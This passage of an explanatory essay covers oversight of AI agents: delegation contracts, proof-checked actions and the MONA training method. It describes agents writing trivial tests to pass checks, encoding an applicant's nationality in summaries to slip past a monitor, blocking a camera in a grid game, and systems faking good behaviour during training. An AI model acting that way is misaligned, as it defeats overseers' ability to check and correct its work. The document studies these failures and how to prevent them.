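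Negotiating, writing and verifying a contract also costs money. Tomašev and colleagues therefore set a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable and unimportant tasks should go ahead without these steps. Suppose a contract costs $4 to write and check, an unchecked task fails one time in twenty, and the check catches every failure. The contract is then worth having only if a failure would cost more than $80.

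The floor can conflict with the rule about splitting. Fifty pieces at $4 each cost $200 before anybody does any work. If the only testable pieces fall below the floor, the principal has to hand over a larger piece on trust or do the job itself.

Tomašev and colleagues accept fixed checkpoints in stable conditions, but when uncertainty is high they want people to step in as problems arise. A failed check, an overspent budget or an unresponsive agent could trigger a response. The system can automatically pass the task to another agent if the failure is reversible, but it must stop the work or call a person if the task is critical and its effects are irreversible.

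This is compatible with the case for gates, which are most useful when a project is uncertain. Tomašev and colleagues are concerned with surprises during the work, which can happen between scheduled reviews. A gate addresses doubt about whether the project is worth finishing, and that doubt may never trigger an alarm. An uncertain project therefore needs both scheduled gates and alarms.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that human overseers will approve requests without thinking if they receive too many, as most of Anthropic's testers did with a dangerous command. They want approval to be easy for routine steps and written reasons to be required when something unusual happens.

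A principal can also hide a harmful project by dividing it into small tasks that each look innocent, and an AI agent that sees only one of them is unlikely to notice the harm. The scheme is still only a design, so it is unclear how often the splitting rule would produce tasks that are both checkable and worth contracting for.

### A proof with every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes checking each action before it is taken, instead of checking each task after it is finished. In its main example, a family's AI agent hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission.

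The contract lets the agent commit at most €2,000, including fees. The agent may send the family's passport only to the designated consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. No formula can rate a hotel, so both sides agree at signing on an "expert", here an AI model with a fixed prompt, and accept its rating. A third party holds the agency's €300 fee in escrow until the work is done.

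That third party is the Airlock, a program that also holds the passport and is the agent's only means of acting on the outside world. Each request must come with a proof, a mathematical argument in a formal language that a computer can check. Write C for the contract's terms and s′ for a situation that the request could lead to. The agent must prove that

C(s′) holds for every possible s′

The proof must hold whatever an outside service replies and whatever information is hidden from the agent. It must also allow for any changes in conditions while the agent prepares it. If the agent has already committed €900 of a €2,000 cap, it can prove that a booking of up to €1,100 respects the cap. It cannot prove this for €1,101, because the statement is false. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the untrusted agent has to find the proof.

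Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the design with an agent that tries to cheat:

| What the agency's agent requests | What happens |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays a commission | Refused, because no qualifying rating is on record |
| Ask the expert to rate Belvedere, then ask again | 5 both times, because the first verdict stands |
| Rate Hotel Aurora, then book it for €900 | Rated 8, and the booking goes through |
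| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Refused, because the recipient is not the consulate |
| Claim the fee while the visa is pending | Refused, because the goal is not yet met |
| Claim the fee after all bookings and the visa | The Airlock releases €300 |

The family does not have to approve the payment, so it cannot withhold a fee the agency has earned. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the €300.

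Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their definitions and theorems in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and had a computer check them. The main result is that the terms hold at every moment whatever the agent does, provided that a list of assumptions is true. The proofs in the travel example are only sketches. Ciliberto and colleagues have not tried the system with AI agents, so no experiment shows whether agents can find real proofs in time or finish useful work at a reasonable cost. They say that a future trial should count completed tasks as well as violations, so that a system could not succeed by refusing everything.

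The proofs protect the family only if the agent has no way around the Airlock and outside services behave as the contract describes. If a hotel could charge more than the booking amount, the family might exceed its €2,000 even though every proof was correct. The terms also have to express what the family wants. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could satisfy every term and still book a useless trip.

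### Checking actions and checking results

The Airlock can stop a forbidden action before it happens. A gate usually finds the damage afterwards, which is too late if the harm can't be undone, as when a passport is leaked. The Airlock also partly answers Branwen, because a program does the checking, and it doesn't get tired or make the agent wait for a person. People instead do their work at the start, when they write the terms.

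But checking each action does not show whether it is worth taking. In the example, the agent can book Hotel Aurora before the consulate has decided on the visa without breaking any term of the contract. If the consulate then refuses, the family recovers its €300 but may owe the hotels up to €2,000. With a 10% chance of refusal and no hotel refunds, the expected loss is €200. A staged contract would make the visa a separate phase and spend nothing on hotels until the consulate had decided. A term forbidding earlier bookings could give the family the same protection, but someone would have to think of it before signing.

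The travel contract also ends only with payment, a refused visa or the deadline, so it gives the family no right to call off the trip if somebody falls ill. The parties could add such a right, but they would have to define when it applies, whereas at a gate the principal can stop for a reason nobody foresaw.

### When no piece can be judged alone

Suppose a battery company wants an AI agent to choose what its laboratory should study for the next five years. Tomašev and colleagues list open-ended research among the tasks that are hard to verify, so under their rule the company should split the job. It could ask the agent for a survey of published work, whose references it can look up; a cost estimate for each research direction, which it can compare with past projects; and a small pilot experiment, which it can repeat.

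The choice can be poor even if all three pieces pass. Its quality depends on how the candidates compare, what rival laboratories discover, and which ideas are missing from the list. Splitting the work further gives the company more facts to check but doesn't show whether the choice is good, so no amount of splitting is enough.

Proofs do not solve this either. The Airlock could cap the agent's spending and keep company data inside, but it needs a precisely stated goal before it can release payment, and "a good research direction" isn't one. The company could appoint an expert and define success as a score of at least 7, but the agent would have to prove only that the expert gave that score, and would have reason to write proposals that please the expert. Ciliberto and colleagues see the same danger in hotel descriptions written to win a good rating, and suggest testing experts on misleading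 cases and limiting repeated requests.

Drexler would have AI systems suggest directions, with the expected costs, benefits and risks of each, and leave the choice to people. If developers reward the adviser for results in the world, it gains by talking the client into a plan. They can remove that incentive by instead rewarding it for how well a plan works once the client has adopted it.

The client still sees only the options the adviser lists, and Branwen notes that a summary can leave out an important drawback. People who stop doing research may also lose the skill to judge it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that an AI agent would otherwise do, to keep them in practice.

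Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving hard-to-verify work to agents with a strong record, and lowering an agent's reputation if an error comes to light after payment. They warn that agents can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. Research directions also produce evidence for such a record slowly. Two consecutive five-year programmes yield two results in a decade, and the company will probably have replaced the AI model before the first result arrives.

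Staged funding can still work here because the principal can decide at a gate without proof. A payment that depends on verification requires a result that both sides can confirm, but at a gate the principal's judgment only has to beat chance by enough to repay the cost of the first phase. Like the drug companies that Lerner and Malmendier studied, the battery company could keep a right to terminate. It could fund six months of work, have its scientists read the results, and stop if they are not convinced.

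The company would have to pay for those six months whatever they produced, so the agent could spend the time badly. The company's scientists may also be unable to tell a promising result from a dull one. They would then approve good and bad directions alike at the gate, and the company could protect itself only by keeping the first budget small and restricting what the AI agent may do with it.

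## Training an AI system to pursue one step at a time

Even with a small budget and restricted access, the battery company's AI agent could use its first six months to make the project more likely to pass the next gate. It could choose a pilot experiment that is almost certain to look promising, or suggest measures of success that the later work will meet easily. Each piece of work might pass its check even though the agent was pursuing the whole project rather than its assigned phase.

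How likely this is depends partly on how the developer trained the agent. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a system attempt a task many times, scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the reward depends on how the whole project turns out, training strengthens any early action that led to a higher final score, including actions that only made the score easier to earn.

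### Reward hacking in one step and in several

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines reward hacking as behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. In the single-step form, one undesired action scores well, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In the multi-step form, the system follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

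Suppose a student writes her own exam in March and takes it in June. Copying an answer in June would be a single-step hack. Writing easy questions in March and learning only their answers would be a multi-step hack, because the easy questions earn no marks by themselves and the few answers she learned would not be enough to pass a proper exam. A teacher who reviews the exam in April may still approve it, because every question is correct.

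Multi-step hacks are also harder to detect. If an AI agent has ten options at each of ten steps, an overseer who judges one step at a time compares ten options ten times, while one who judges whole plans has ten billion to compare. Early steps can also damage the evidence the overseer will use later.

### One task under two training rules

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method meant to remove the reward for such plans. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each action using only the reward for that step. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer, either a person or a program, judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the work.

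Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the rewards at successive steps, and γ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first action to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

MONA trains it to maximise

(immediate result) + (overseer's approval)

The overseer has to judge the step without seeing what it led to. No later reward reaches the first action.

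In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tasks, an AI agent first writes tests for a small program and then writes the program. One problem asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers. A rater scores the tests, and the tests then score the program. These made-up rewards show the difference, with γ = 1:

| Tests the agent writes | Rating of the tests | Score for the program | Ordinary training compares | MONA compares at step one |
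|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied lists, many out of order | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| The same sorted list ten times | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the repeated list. The agent loses 0.2 on the rating but gains 0.4 later, because a program that returns its input unchanged passes every test. MONA favours the varied lists because the later 0.4 doesn't count towards the first step's reward. At the second step, both methods reward the agent for passing its tests, but under MONA only a program that sorts can pass them.

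In the real experiment, the program's score counted ten times as much as the rating of the tests. With that weighting, the two totals in the example become 0.69 and 1.07, so the incentive is stronger. The weighting does not change which tests MONA rewards most.

In this example, ordinary training already includes a check between the steps, since the rater scores the tests before the agent writes any code. But the agent can accept a slightly lower score for its tests in exchange for a better result at the end. Backloaded pay gives a human agent the same interest in the final result to keep them working through the early phases.

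Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the present situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

### Three test settings

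Farquhar and colleagues compared the two rules in three settings with the same rewards, so that only the training rule differed. The first two settings had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. The third was a simple grid game with up to 50 steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the percentages in the last row from data that the team released.

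| Setting | Hack available | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Write tests that almost any program passes | Higher reward in training, worse programs on separate, thorough tests | Lower reward, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide from the summary | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Scored above the limit for decisions that ignore nationality | Scored close to that limit |
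| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera, then push in two boxes | Hacked in 91.5% of cases, did the task as intended in 7.7% | 0.0% and 99.9% |

In the first setting, the agents under ordinary training were hacking openly after about 500 rounds. Later they often wrote the same test ten times, along with a program that always returned the same value. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it already solved such problems well, which left little for training to improve. That instruction makes the setting more artificial, but they say that ordinary training also led to hacking without it, while the model learned nothing new under MONA.

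In the loan data, nationality always indicated the right decision, while the applicant's income and expenses indicated it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, and neither kind of agent set it off. But the agents from ordinary training had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. One described a Welsh teacher's debts as low relative to her income, but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English teacher had left. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, these agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed.

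An agent can learn to conceal its reasoning even when nobody penalises it for being open. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agents still hid it, so the monitor may not have taught them to do so. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The grid game provides the clearest evidence that MONA changes what training rewards. The researchers started one agent with a strategy that always blocked the camera, and the agent stopped doing this after training with MONA. In the other two settings, an agent might not have learned the hack because it rarely tried it, though the researchers confirmed that MONA agents in the programming task did try it.

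A further experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't settle on it, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

### The cost in performance

In the first two settings, MONA agents earned less measured reward than ordinary agents, which earned their extra reward by cheating. In other work, MONA agents could lose reward because the overseer fails to recognise a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, made in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it badly at the time, so MONA would have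 had difficulty producing it.

A MONA system can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each step equals the result an expert would get by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained system then scores at least as well as the expert, because it always chooses the step from which the expert would get the best result. MONA loses no performance if the overseer can perfectly foresee the best continuation, but in practice the size of any loss depends on the overseer.

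Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on today's systems. They think better monitoring and correcting faults as they appear are usually enough. They see a stronger case for MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor is unreliable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the method as a possible safeguard and notes that it reduces performance. No developer appears to have reported training a released model with MONA. Some ordinary chatbot training resembles it, because people rate single replies and the system learns to get high ratings. That training has led chatbots to flatter users, which MONA can't prevent.

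### What the overseer can foresee

In the worked example, MONA pushed the agent towards the varied lists because the rater gave them 0.9 and the repeated list 0.7. In the real experiment, the rater was a language model instructed to check whether each test was valid and correct. Those instructions don't explain such a gap, because ten copies of one correct test should have received full marks. If both kinds of list had received the same rating, MONA would have pushed the agent towards neither.

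Filan (2025) raised this objection in an interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's lead contributors. Lindner replied that the rater probably also favoured fuller tests without being told to, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA agents did not write trivial ones. He defended this as a fair model of a human who can't judge tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA therefore needs an overseer who finds the preparation for a hack slightly worse than honest work, even if that overseer can't recognise the hack itself.

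The overseer also has to judge without using the real outcome. In a test in the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues instead rated each summary by giving it to an unchanging copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The hacking came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. Giving the second phase to a different AI agent therefore does not limit the first agent's aim if the first agent's reward still depends on the second agent's result.

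More capable forecasters can also bring the problem back. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market, in which traders bet on results, to estimate how well each summary will score. Traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

MONA is compatible with staged contracting, in which the principal pays for a phase in order to learn from its results, if the principal uses those results only to decide whether to continue and the developer does not use them to reward the step that produced them. Keeping these uses separate takes discipline, because a developer that trains twenty versions with MONA and keeps the one with the best final results is still selecting for final results.

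Real overseers will also often be programs that imitate human judgement, and Heath tested a simple version in the grid game. Two small models learned from examples to estimate how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and the difference between these estimates served as the approval. The best run had no hacks, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. The result shows that learned approval can be too poor to teach the task, but it doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe once the agent became competent.

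### What counts as a step

MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a step. In the programming task, some agents wrote programs that listed each test and its expected answer instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalising long programs, since a list of answers is longer than a real solution. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to find and fix than multi-step ones, and recommend making each step as large as an overseer can accurately evaluate.

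The recommendation is harder to follow as AI agents take on longer phases. If a developer treats an hour of uninterrupted coding as one step, the agent can write easy tests in the first ten minutes and benefit from passing them in the last ten, because one reward covers the whole hour. Shorter steps prevent this but require more ratings, and raters must be able to tell whether a small piece of work is useful before seeing the rest.

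As a middle course, a developer can train each action on the rewards of the next few steps. In the grid game, looking further ahead helped agents complete the task when the overseer's judgement was poor, but made hacking more likely. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agents could look further ahead without learning to hack. A developer could therefore set a longer horizon if the shortest hack took many steps, but in a real task the developer won't know how many it takes.

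Training with a short horizon doesn't rule out multi-step reward hacks. An agent can take the first step of one by accident if that step also looks good on its own, and then learn to exploit the position it has reached. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for such hacks.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also casts doubt on whether changing which actions receive credit for a reward will be enough. It adapted a set of simple safety games for language models and concluded that hacking follows from training capable models on imperfect measures. This criticism applies to standard fixes, and MONA goes further than these by giving actions no credit for later rewards. But a MONA agent still learns from an imperfect measure within each step.

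### A limited task and a limited aim

A developer can limit an AI agent's task to one phase and end its work there. The agents that left their bounded test in July 2026 had limits of this kind, which don't stop an agent from sacrificing something in the present phase for a later advantage. MONA removes one source of longer-term aims, the reward for later results, but an agent may acquire them in other ways.

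The overseer's approval may itself teach the system to plan beyond a single step. Filan described an argument by Richard Ngo about an AI system that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer approves the first paragraph after imagining the finished book. If she imagines a book that sells well and misses that it will be propaganda for AI, her approval rewards the first step of a long plan. The system would then learn to plan beyond the paragraph, although training only ever rewarded single paragraphs. Approval still offers protection because the plan has to appeal to the overseer at every paragraph, whereas a reward based on sales would also favour plans she had never imagined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval.

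A system may also carry over longer aims from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers a deceptive system that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. A system that cared only about the present step would have no reason to do this, because it would be giving up reward now for a later gain. But the post warns that training might still produce deceptive systems, because a short-sighted training rule doesn't guarantee that the system itself will value only the present step.

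An AI system that pursues only reward may still pursue rewards that come after the current step. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asks whether such a system would respond to a promise that a reward would be calculated and given long after the task ended. If so, cutting off later rewards in training would not make it indifferent to them.

What a system learns from a reward can also affect its behaviour well beyond the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models in an environment that allowed reward hacking and found that they became more misaligned on other evaluations. That is a reason to prevent even harmless hacks during training. Inoculation prompting worked as a remedy. It tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to cheat in general. Giving the model documents meant to instil a belief that would stop the spread did not work, even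 though tests of the model's behaviour suggested that it had adopted the belief.

An agent could similarly pass MONA's tests without having a limited aim. Farquhar and colleagues measured whether their agents hacked in the settings where they had trained, and those agents were small models or players of a grid game. A stronger test would put a MONA agent into an unfamiliar project with several phases, where a small sacrifice in the first phase would make the last one much easier, and see whether it made that sacrifice.
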